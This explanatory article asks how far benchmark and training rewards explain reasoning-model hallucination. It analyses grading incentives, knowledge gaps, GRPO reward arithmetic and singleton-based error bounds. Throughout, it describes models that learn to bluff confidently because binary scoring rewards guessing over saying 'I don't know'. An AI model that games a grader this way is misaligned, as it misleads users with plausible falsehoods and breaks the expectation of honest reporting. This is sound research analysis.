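# How much of reasoning-model hallucination the grading-incentive account explains

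## What needs explaining, and what would count as explaining part of it?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an example. Company staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and also got his birthday wrong. The chatbot could have abstained, or declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

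Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, use "hallucination" more broadly, for any output that lacks support under the terms of the task. By their definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination if the task was to answer from a particular document and the statement isn't in it. The narrower sense fits the problem of guessing better, because a guess is a problem when it is false. Neither sense implies an intention to mislead. Yu and colleagues reserve "deception" for cases with evidence of goal-directed concealment, and a false answer alone is not such evidence.

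### From next-word prediction to reasoning models

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It learns the patterns of fluent language, but nothing in the text marks statements as true or false. Most of the facts the model can later recall without looking them up come from this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate demonstrations of good responses. In preference tuning, people compare alternative responses, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the methods that reduce hallucination.

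A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. To make one, developers apply much more reinforcement learning, or training by reward, using questions with checkable answers. Given a mathematics problem, for example, the model writes several attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The simplest option is a binary correctness reward, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know."

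*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the now dominant training recipe to DeepSeek's R1 model. Reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured output in a mixture of languages. A preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning fixed this, and most developers now do both. OpenAI similarly describes training its "o-series" reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but the description omits how abstaining affects the reward.

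### The PersonQA figures

Much of the worry about false answers from reasoning models goes back to one small table in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI (2025) published on April 16 of that year. A system card is the safety document that accompanies a model's release. PersonQA, one of the tests in the card, consists of questions about people that can be answered from public facts. In the table below, the columns for correct and wrong answers are OpenAI's, and the other figures are calculated from them.

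| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The arithmetic assumes that OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions. The card does not state this explicitly, but correct and wrong answers never add up to more than 100% in any of its rows, and they add up to exactly 100% for o3 on a second test, SimpleQA.

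Reasoning models often give false answers when they could say that they don't know. For example, o3 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, o1, but it also answered twice as many incorrectly. It gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to only 8% of the questions, compared with 37% for o1. This is puzzling because a long chain of reasoning should give a model a chance to detect that it lacks a fact.

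OpenAI offered a different explanation for each model. It expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true claims and more false ones. It added that the cause needed more research.

The table deserves some caution. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, pointed out that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI and that he knew of no further published details about it. He also doubted that a move from 0.16 to 0.33 merited the dozens of headlines it got. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions on many subjects, the gap was much smaller: o1 was wrong on 44% and o3 on 51%. OpenAI has since withdrawn these models from production, and the figures are now useful mainly because they started the argument.

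### Two ways to count errors

The last column of the table ranks o3 and o4-mini in the opposite order from the column of wrong answers. o4-mini is clearly worse on one of these measures, and o3 is slightly worse on the other. Researchers use "hallucination rate" for both, which has caused a lot of confusion.

The error share is wrong answers divided by all questions. It is what a user experiences who asks a question and wants to know the chance of being told something false. The non-correct error rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the latter. Their benchmark, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, puts 6,000 difficult factual questions to a model without tools, and they compute

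i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. At launch xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their non-correct error rates were 64% and 81%. Multiplying by the 61% that each failed to get right gives error shares of about 39% and 49%. Here the two measures agree on the order, since the two models knew about equally much.

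The two measures diverge when models differ in how much they know. A model that gets 99 questions out of 100 right and bluffs on the last one has an error share of 1% and a non-correct error rate of 100%. The news site The Decoder therefore reads a high rate as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. That is roughly correct, but the rate doesn't measure how many false statements a user will see. A model with modest knowledge can also have a low rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Its absence from the top three on net score (correct minus incorrect answers) implies that it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

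### Four candidate causes

The grading-incentive account holds that models hallucinate because training rewards and benchmark scores give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues have argued this for benchmarks in particular. A simpler explanation is the knowledge gap, where the model did not learn the fact in pretraining and so cannot produce it. Another possible explanation is poor self-knowledge, where the model's confidence, internal or stated, is a poor guide to which questions it would answer correctly. A fourth is error accumulation, where a long chain of reasoning adds steps that may be false and later steps reuse them, making a wrong final answer more likely.

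Few researchers treat these explanations as exclusive. Kalai and colleagues hold that gaps in the training data initially cause hallucinations and that accuracy-based scoring perpetuates them. Jackson and colleagues cite that argument with approval, and in the same paragraph fault models for failing to recognize the limits of their knowledge. *REIN* (2026), a proposal for training reasoning models, distinguishes hallucinations in which flawed inference steps propagate to the conclusion from those in which the model lacks the required fact. It proposes rewarding the model for abstaining when it lacks the fact.

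That remedy does not supply the missing facts. A change of reward can prevent errors that would not have occurred without a knowledge gap, so its success does not show that the gap played no part in causing them. Any attempt to say how much of the hallucination comes from incentives eventually faces this problem, which a little algebra makes easier to see.

### Making "how much" precise

Take a test and a model. Let k be the share of the questions that the model can answer, and u = 1 − k the share that it cannot. Call them known and unknown questions. The model attempts a proportion A_k of the known questions and A_u of the unknown ones, and abstains on the rest. When it guesses at an unknown question, it is right with probability g. When it attempts a known question, it slips and gets it wrong anyway with probability s. The error share is then

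W = u·A_u·(1 − g) + k·A_k·s

The first product counts failed guesses and the second counts slips.

Each candidate cause enters the formula differently. Knowledge gaps set u, and error accumulation raises s. Rewards change both answering rates, A_k and A_u, because a model trained towards answering will attempt more questions of either kind. Self-knowledge limits how far A_u can fall without lowering A_k too.

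To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the model can answer half of the questions (k = 0.5) and attempts every known question (A_k = 1) and nearly every unknown one (A_u = 0.95). It guesses right one time in twenty (g = 0.05) and slips one time in twenty-five (s = 0.04). Failed guesses come to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.451 and slips to 0.5 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.020, so W = 0.471. The table compares this model with two altered versions that have the same g and s.

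| Version | k | A_u | A_k | Error share W | Share correct | Non-correct error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.471 | 0.504 | 95% |
| Less willing to answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.161 | 0.440 | 29% |
| More knowledge | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.126 | 0.869 | 96% |

Changing only the model's willingness to answer cuts the error share by 66%, and changing only what it knows cuts the share by 73%. These reductions add up to 139%, so they can't be the separate shares of hallucination caused by incentives and by ignorance, though someone who ran only one of the experiments might read its result that way.

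The arithmetic is correct, but the two experiments remove many of the same errors. A failed guess requires both a missing fact and a willingness to answer without it, so removing either one prevents the error. Making both changes together lowers W to 0.061, a cut of 87%. Because of the overlap, no single percentage can be the incentive's share of W, just as no single percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Dividing the total among the causes requires an extra rule for assigning the overlap.

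We can say how far W would fall if one thing changed and the rest stayed the same, but the answer depends on where the model starts. If the model already knows 90% of the answers, the same reduction in willingness lowers W from 0.126 to 0.061, a cut of 52% instead of 66%. Slips also make up a larger share of the better-informed model's errors, 29% compared with 4% at the starting point, though s is the same in both.

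The bottom row also shows that the measured effect of extra knowledge depends heavily on the choice of measure. Extra knowledge removes almost three quarters of the false answers but leaves the non-correct error rate almost unchanged, though slightly higher. Judging the rival explanations by that rate alone therefore more or less assumes that knowledge does not matter.

The gap between the two answering rates depends on self-knowledge. The less willing model in the table declines only a tenth of the questions it could have answered and attempts fewer than a third of those it could not, so it needs a fairly reliable way of telling them apart. Without one, A_k would have to fall to 0.3 along with A_u. W would then be 0.149, about as good as before, but correct answers would drop from 50% of the questions to 15%. Few developers would ship such a model, whatever the reward. A demonstration that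 rewards can produce abstention is therefore incomplete unless it reports how many correct answers were lost.

The 66% is due to willingness to answer, so rewards explain it only to the extent that they determine that willingness. A line in the prompt, preference tuning, or the demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning can also change it. The value of k in the formula depends on the model, the test, and the conditions under which the model is tested. Jackson and colleagues filter their questions for difficulty against leading models, which raises u for every model. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that extra computation at answering time improves recall within a single fixed model, so even what counts as known can change with the length of the reasoning.

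The formula cannot identify the causes of the PersonQA results, because two published numbers per model do not determine five unknowns, but it can rule out error accumulation as the only difference between o1 and o3. Slips turn right answers into wrong ones without changing the number of attempts, and attempts rose from 63% of the questions to 92%, if the remainder were all abstentions. A gain in knowledge would increase attempts, but the added answers would mostly be correct, whereas wrong answers rose by 17 points and correct ones by 12. The pattern looks like a greater willingness to answer, which agrees with OpenAI's remark about more claims overall. Without a change in willingness, the same pattern would require a large gain in knowledge and a large rise in slips at the same time. The figures do not show why o3 was more willing to answer.

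### The level and the rise

W is how often a given model states falsehoods on a given test. Complaints about reasoning models are often about the rise in W when a developer puts a model through reasoning training. An explanation can account well for the level of W but poorly for the rise, or the reverse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model in the example attempted 60% of unknown questions before reasoning training and 95% after it, and that nothing else changed. W would rise from 0.305 to 0.471, and the shift in willingness would account for the entire increase of 0.166. Raising k to 0.9 would still remove 73% of the level. If the shift came from a binary correctness reward, the grading-incentive account would fully explain the rise, but knowledge gaps would still have the larger effect on the level.

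Knowledge gaps also affect the size of the rise. With k, g and s fixed and every known question attempted, the change in W is u·(1 − g) times the change in A_u, so missing facts multiply the effect of any increase in the model's tendency to answer. With u at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same training would have added 0.033 to W. But a gap that existed before the training and remains afterwards cannot be what changed. The same is true of accuracy-based benchmarks, which were used to evaluate models before reasoning training existed. For the incentive to explain a rise, it must have become stronger or started acting on the model more directly, as a reward does in reinforcement learning.

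PersonQA does not measure a rise in this sense, because OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on chains of thought too. It compares reasoning models, which may differ in size, data and rewards all at once.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a general rise in hallucination to explain. Hu and colleagues see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but report disagreement about whether this holds for models that have gone through every stage of training. One group found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either alone tends to increase it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increases it even after supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues set a stricter standard for showing a trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. One specified change, with everything else matched, must improve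 the first and lower the second. None of the 58 sources they reviewed meets this standard. Some compare whole training recipes, in which data, rewards and optimization vary together, while others keep one model fixed but don't separately measure its reasoning ability. Yu and colleagues add that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

The grading-incentive account explains part of the level if changing the reward, while holding the model's knowledge fixed, lowers W without an equal loss of correct answers. It explains part of the rise if repeating the reasoning training from the same starting model, but with a reward that gives credit for abstaining, produces a smaller increase.

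## What does the grading-incentive account claim?

The account comes mainly from Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They released a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* on April 22, 2026. In the part of their argument about pretraining, they prove lower bounds on the errors a model will make about arbitrary facts. The rest addresses why false answers survive the later stages of training, which developers use partly to remove them. In the preprint, they compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

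### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right scores p points on average by giving it and 0 by abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1/365. Guessing also carries no risk, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0.

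Kalai and colleagues state this formally as their Observation 1. They define a binary grader as one that awards only 0 or 1 and gives every abstention 0. The test-taker knows these rules but not which answer is correct. They assume that the number of plausible responses is finite and that at least one response other than an abstention is correct. The probabilities that each of these responses is correct therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one response has some chance of earning a point and on average scores higher than every abstention. The short proof applies to any model, including one that can search the web, because a search sometimes fails to find the answer.

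Right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing only if some real answer is correct, which depends on the questions the test's writers include. Many questions on BBQ, a test of social bias, describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to decide. The correct answer is that we can't tell, so a model that guesses loses the point.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0, the expected score from answering is

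p − L(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t. The table shows an example in which a model is 30% confident in its best answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

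The row with L = 1 gives the net score, correct answers minus wrong ones. A test can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. With t at 0.75, a model with a 30% chance of being right would get 0.75 points for abstaining but an average of only 0.3 for answering, so it does better to abstain.

Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. Benchmarks should state the penalty in the question itself, which makes it an open rubric, and the best-known benchmarks should do this because separate hallucination tests get little attention. Stating the penalty matters because the right level of caution depends on it. A model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty, L, is 1 point but not if it is 3.

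### How common is right-or-wrong scoring?

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of the ten benchmarks on them give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), and SWE-bench, in which a model must repair real software and gets credit only if the repair passes the tests.

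The tenth is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, but a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations can get a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may well get the lower score. Automatic graders also sometimes mark long, wrong solutions to mathematics problems as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

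Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked the leaderboards for their influence. One of them stopped updating in 2025. Another, Stanford's HELM, belongs to a collection of hundreds of evaluations, a fraction of which accept "I don't know". But developers report results on many of the same tests when they announce a model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on all three.

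The survey counts how many benchmarks reward guessing, but the size of the reward varies widely. A model that guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays gains fewer than three points on average, while guessing at 1,000 four-option questions gains it about 250. Several of the ten tests also have little to do with recalling facts. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and it's hard to see what abstaining would mean there. The account can explain false answers about people and dates only if a habit rewarded on exams and coding problems carries over to questions of fact.

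### Two small models on SimpleQA

The *Nature* article and OpenAI's blog post about the preprint both compare o4-mini with the small version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The figures in OpenAI's post come from the GPT-5 system card, while Kalai and colleagues reran the test for the *Nature* article. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI says that a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

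| Model and source | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, *Nature* rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, *Nature* rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, system card | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, system card | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The rerun used an outside service with its default settings, which may account for some of the difference. In both versions, o4-mini gives about three times as many wrong answers or more, but ranking the two models by accuracy would still put it first.

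In the rerun, o4-mini's extra guessing mostly added wrong answers. It attempted 97.4% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 36.8%, a difference of 60.6 points. o4-mini got 4.6 points more correct answers and 56 points more wrong ones. The two models can probably answer roughly the same questions correctly, since both got between 20% and 22% right when instructed to make their best guess. If so, about one in thirteen of o4-mini's additional answers was right. Under a penalty of L = 1, GPT-5 mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2, while a program that always printed "I don't know" would score zero.

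The comparison illustrates well how accuracy scores hide wrong answers, but it is weak evidence about what caused them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the small GPT-5 reasoning model is the successor to o4-mini. As with the PersonQA results, the models may differ in data and size as well as rewards.

### Selection and training

Observation 1 concerns a test-taker who knows how the test will be scored and wants the points. A deployed model asked for somebody's birthday is not taking a benchmark, so the observation alone does not explain why the model guesses. The explanation also needs a process by which a scoring rule makes the model guess habitually, even outside a test.

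Grading can encourage guessing in two ways, which people often conflate. In training, a reinforcement learning reward that treats abstention like a wrong answer changes the model's weights directly. In selection, developers compare models, datasets and training methods by their accuracy and keep whatever scores higher, which favours versions that guess. A company can change its own training reward without asking anyone, but if selection is the problem, its managers also have to accept a lower place on the leaderboards or persuade the people who run them to change the scoring.

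Kalai and colleagues argue mostly for selection, in which scores influence developers' choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. They add that methods for reducing hallucination often lower accuracy, which discourages developers from adopting them. The preprint is less precise on this point. In its abstract, they write that both training and evaluation reward guessing, but in the section on later training they discuss benchmarks and never analyse a reinforcement learning reward. The later version also narrowed the claim by changing the title from *Why language models hallucinate* to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

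OpenAI's blog post states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". This is surely right, since running a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights. The post also says that models "will keep learning to guess" as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses, which sounds more like training. The two statements are compatible if "learning" refers to what happens over several generations of models, as developers keep the models that score better. But a reader could easily take the word to mean that benchmark scores are the training reward.

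To support the argument about selection, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced wrong answers for all four frontier models they tried, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. The paper has no record of companies' decisions, so it doesn't show whether developers actually reject such methods.

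The SimpleQA comparison counts slightly against a strong version of the selection argument. OpenAI replaced o4-mini with a model that was less accurate on this test but made far fewer errors, even though the leaderboards had not changed their scoring. Better results on other tests may have made up for the lower accuracy. Still, the pressure from accuracy scores was evidently too weak to stop a developer that cared about abstention from releasing the model.

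### How a binary reward acts on abstention

The training explanation needs a mechanism, and the clearest one to work through is group-normalised reinforcement learning. The usual version is called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Once a program has given a reward r to each of the model's answers to a question, the trainer calculates the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

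Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, points out that every answer in the group is scored against the same mean and standard deviation. So the advantage of an abstention depends on how well the model's other attempts at the question went.

In a group of eight samples with two right answers, five wrong answers and one abstention, a binary correctness reward gives each right answer 1 and each of the other six samples 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. The wrong answers and the abstention each have an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

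Training can favour attempting a question over abstaining, even when wrong answers and abstentions get the same negative advantage, because right and wrong answers both begin with a decision to attempt the question. The advantages of the seven attempts, two right and five wrong, add up to 2 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +0.58, against −0.58 for the abstention. The update therefore discourages five particular wrong answers but on balance encourages attempting. The willingness to attempt can carry over to other questions, where those five wrong answers are unlikely to come up again.

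The next table repeats the calculation for groups of eight that contain one abstention and different numbers of right answers.

| Right | Wrong | Abstaining | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 7 | 1 | none in the group | 0 |

Training pushes hardest against abstaining when the model is nearly always right, which is desirable because the model should answer in those cases. The push weakens as correct guesses become rarer. If no sample in a group is right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) explicitly assumes in its main theorem that a group is learnable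 only if its rewards vary.

A binary correctness reward therefore does not directly discourage abstention on hopeless questions, though people often describe it as if it did. It raises A_k, the share of known questions that the model attempts. A_u rises too only if the habit of answering generalizes from questions where attempts sometimes succeed to questions where they never do. How far it generalizes depends on how well the model tells these apart, so the incentive account relies on self-knowledge even here.

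Few questions are completely hopeless, however, because a guess can be right by luck. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 34% of the time. For a birthday guessed at random, the figure is about 2%. For a multiple-choice question with four options, it is 90%, so training will often reward blind guessing. Lucky answers are also more likely in larger groups. With 64 attempts at the same 5% chance, at least one succeeds 96% of the time, though the push against abstaining is usually weaker in such a group than in a group of eight with one success.

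The mechanism also requires the model to abstain sometimes during training. If all eight samples in a group attempt the question, the advantages of the attempts add up to zero, and there is no abstention to discourage. A model that already answers every question when reinforcement learning begins cannot learn to guess more often, so we would have to look for the origin of its guessing in an earlier stage.

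Small training experiments do find the effect. *TruthRL* (2025) compared reward schemes under GRPO and found that a binary reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero. This reward gave wrong answers and abstentions −1 rather than 0, but GRPO normalises rewards, which cancels the difference. *KARL* (2026) trained models on short factual questions with rewards of 1 and 0, and found that accuracy improved and abstention disappeared. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) says that, under the standard reward, models that search for information also fail to learn when to abstain.

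All three papers propose a replacement for the binary reward, so their authors had some interest in finding fault with it. The result still matches what the arithmetic predicts for training on questions that models can sometimes answer. The evidence from *KARL* concerns factual questions, but much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses mathematics and code, and the link from those to questions about people is less direct. We also don't know whether the arithmetic describes o3 or other commercial models, because their developers have not published how they reward an abstention.

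The standard design is easy to change. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) says that short-question training usually gives 0 to both wrong and uncertain answers, and it rewards uncertain answers with 1 instead. If right answers earned 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, the abstention in the group with two right answers would have an advantage of +0.44 instead of −0.58.

### What the account predicts

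The account's most direct prediction is that if the training reward causes guessing, the same model should guess less after training with credit for abstaining than after training with a binary correctness reward.

A sharper test, based on the arithmetic of group normalisation, is to change the questions and keep the reward the same. Training on questions that the model never gets right should have almost no effect on abstention, because the advantages are all 0. Training on questions that it gets right a quarter or half of the time should reduce abstention considerably, including on unfamiliar questions. Multiple-choice questions should reduce it faster than the same questions without the options, as long as the model sometimes abstains at the start. If abstention fell equally in all these cases, something other than the reward would have to be responsible.

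The account also predicts which questions a model will get wrong. If a guess raises the expected score only because errors carry no penalty, the model should have little confidence in it. A model that assigns 95% to a false answer would give it even under a penalty of L = 9, where the threshold for answering is 90%, so the lack of a penalty can't explain that answer. The account therefore explains less of the hallucination when a larger share of errors is made with high confidence.

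The account also predicts that stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt should make a model abstain more, mainly on the questions it would have got wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing accuracy and errors at several stated confidence thresholds. Success would mean that the model had kept some ability to detect when it was guessing, but would not show whether training or selection had made guessing the default.

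Selection is harder to test from outside because companies make the relevant decisions internally. Their records should contain methods that reduced errors but that developers dropped for lowering accuracy too much. Outsiders could test for selection if the main leaderboards began to penalise wrong answers. Models developed after the change should then abstain more than their predecessors, even if their developers left the reinforcement learning reward unchanged.

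## How much would gaps in pretraining knowledge cause on their own?

A model that lacks a fact can abstain, so the gap alone does not cause a false answer. But pretraining teaches a model to give answers about as often as they appear in its training text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model has a minimum error rate. Their proof is the best argument for the knowledge-gap explanation.

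### Generating statements and judging them

The proof connects writing text with a judging task, in which a program has to decide whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training data, which the proof assumes is error-free. The other half are drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods.

Any language model can do this task without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible false ones. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise to reject it. If this rule misjudges a share m of the test statements, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least

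2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text that the rule accepts and the share of the model's own text that it accepts.

One way the rule can go wrong is by accepting a falsehood, which happens only when the model writes that falsehood with probability above 1/|E|. The same falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to m.

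If the rule rejects valid statements, those statements make up twice as large a share of real text as they do of the test. When δ is small, the share of the model's output that falls below the threshold is about equal to their share of real text. Valid statements below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

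Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data. Of the 365 possible statements about it, one is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It classifies the false statements correctly and the true one incorrectly. The true statement makes up half of the test, so m is 0.5. The rule accepts nothing from either source, so δ is 0. The minimum error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

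### Facts that appear only once

A real training set covers some birthdays and not others. To handle this, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random, so that no pattern in the known birthdays helps with the unknown ones. They call a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. If singletons make up a share sr of the N training examples, then with a probability of at least 99% the error rate is at least

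sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

In the article's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out correction terms, which matter for small training sets. With those terms included and δ at 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that, with a billion examples, would almost certainly be wrong no more than 20% of the time, so the minimum is nearly exact for large training sets.

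The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with 200 people mentioned once each and 100 people mentioned eight times each. Those mentioned once account for 20% of the mentions but two thirds of the people. The theorem weights its error rate the same way, because it assumes that famous people are also asked about more often. A benchmark of deliberately obscure questions would produce more errors than the theorem's minimum suggests.

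The share of facts a model has seen exactly once can be used to estimate how often it will meet facts it has never seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", the probability that the next item in a sample will be new. If we remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton and the person doesn't appear among the other 999. So the next mention has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new.

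The errors in the theorem therefore come from people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The calibrated model in the supplement remembers every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and guesses only the rest. The result therefore doesn't imply that models can't remember what they have read only once.

### When the minimum does not apply

Several unrealistic assumptions make the minimum too low. Real training data contain falsehoods, users ask questions that differ from those in the training data, and there are many ways to write the same fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in each case.

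Calibration is different, because without it the minimum error rate can disappear. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining keeps the calibration error, δ, small. If δ were not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together would improve the model's next-word predictions, and training tends to find improvements that simple. The requirement is weak enough that even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it.

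A model that remembers every birthday in its training data and answers "I don't know" about everyone else would make no errors. The theorem would still hold, because δ would rise to about 0.2 and cancel the 20% of singletons. Real text gives dates where this model abstains, so the model imitates the text poorly, though it is a better source of birthdays. Later training can push a model in this direction. Kalai and colleagues accept that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's summary of the work lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception.

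The theorem covers two terms in the earlier formula for the error share, u (the share of unknown questions) and A_u (the share of those that the model attempts). A calibrated model attempts unknown questions as often as they are answered in its training text. If the response to half of those questions in the text were "I don't know", the model would respond the same way, and the same missing facts would cause half as many errors. Since most text states facts rather than admitting ignorance, a model can learn to guess before anyone rewards it for a correct answer. This weakens the grading-incentive account's explanation of where guessing comes from, but not its explanation of why later training fails to remove it.

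### Invented references

Kalai and colleagues point out that models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though a published work usually appears in many places, such as the writer's web page and CV, publication servers and other people's reference lists. Few references should be singletons, so the theorem gives no reason to expect many errors in them.

They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They classify this as a poor model, which their theory treats as a separate source of error. They illustrate it with an old kind of language model that chooses each word based only on the previous two. Such a model cannot tell "She lost it and was completely out of…" from "He lost it and was completely out of…", because both end in the same two words. If the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be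 wrong at least half the time over the two sentences, however often they appear in its training data.

A high error rate on references is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum. But counting singletons fails to explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, and the article has no experiment on whether unreliable storage explains it instead. A reference that appeared repeatedly in training but that the model did not store reliably is still a knowledge gap, though we can't predict it from the number of mentions.

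### A test of the singleton prediction

The article cites one experimental follow-up, Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They first trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The increase should have been about twice as large for a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it.

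They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons led to fewer falsehoods. They could also reduce falsehoods without adding facts. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each late in the training of a small T5 model, falsehoods in freely generated text fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about some biographies, so it generated uncertain ones less often. This fits the theory, in which a model can make fewer errors with the same knowledge if it gives up calibration. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased falsehoods, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

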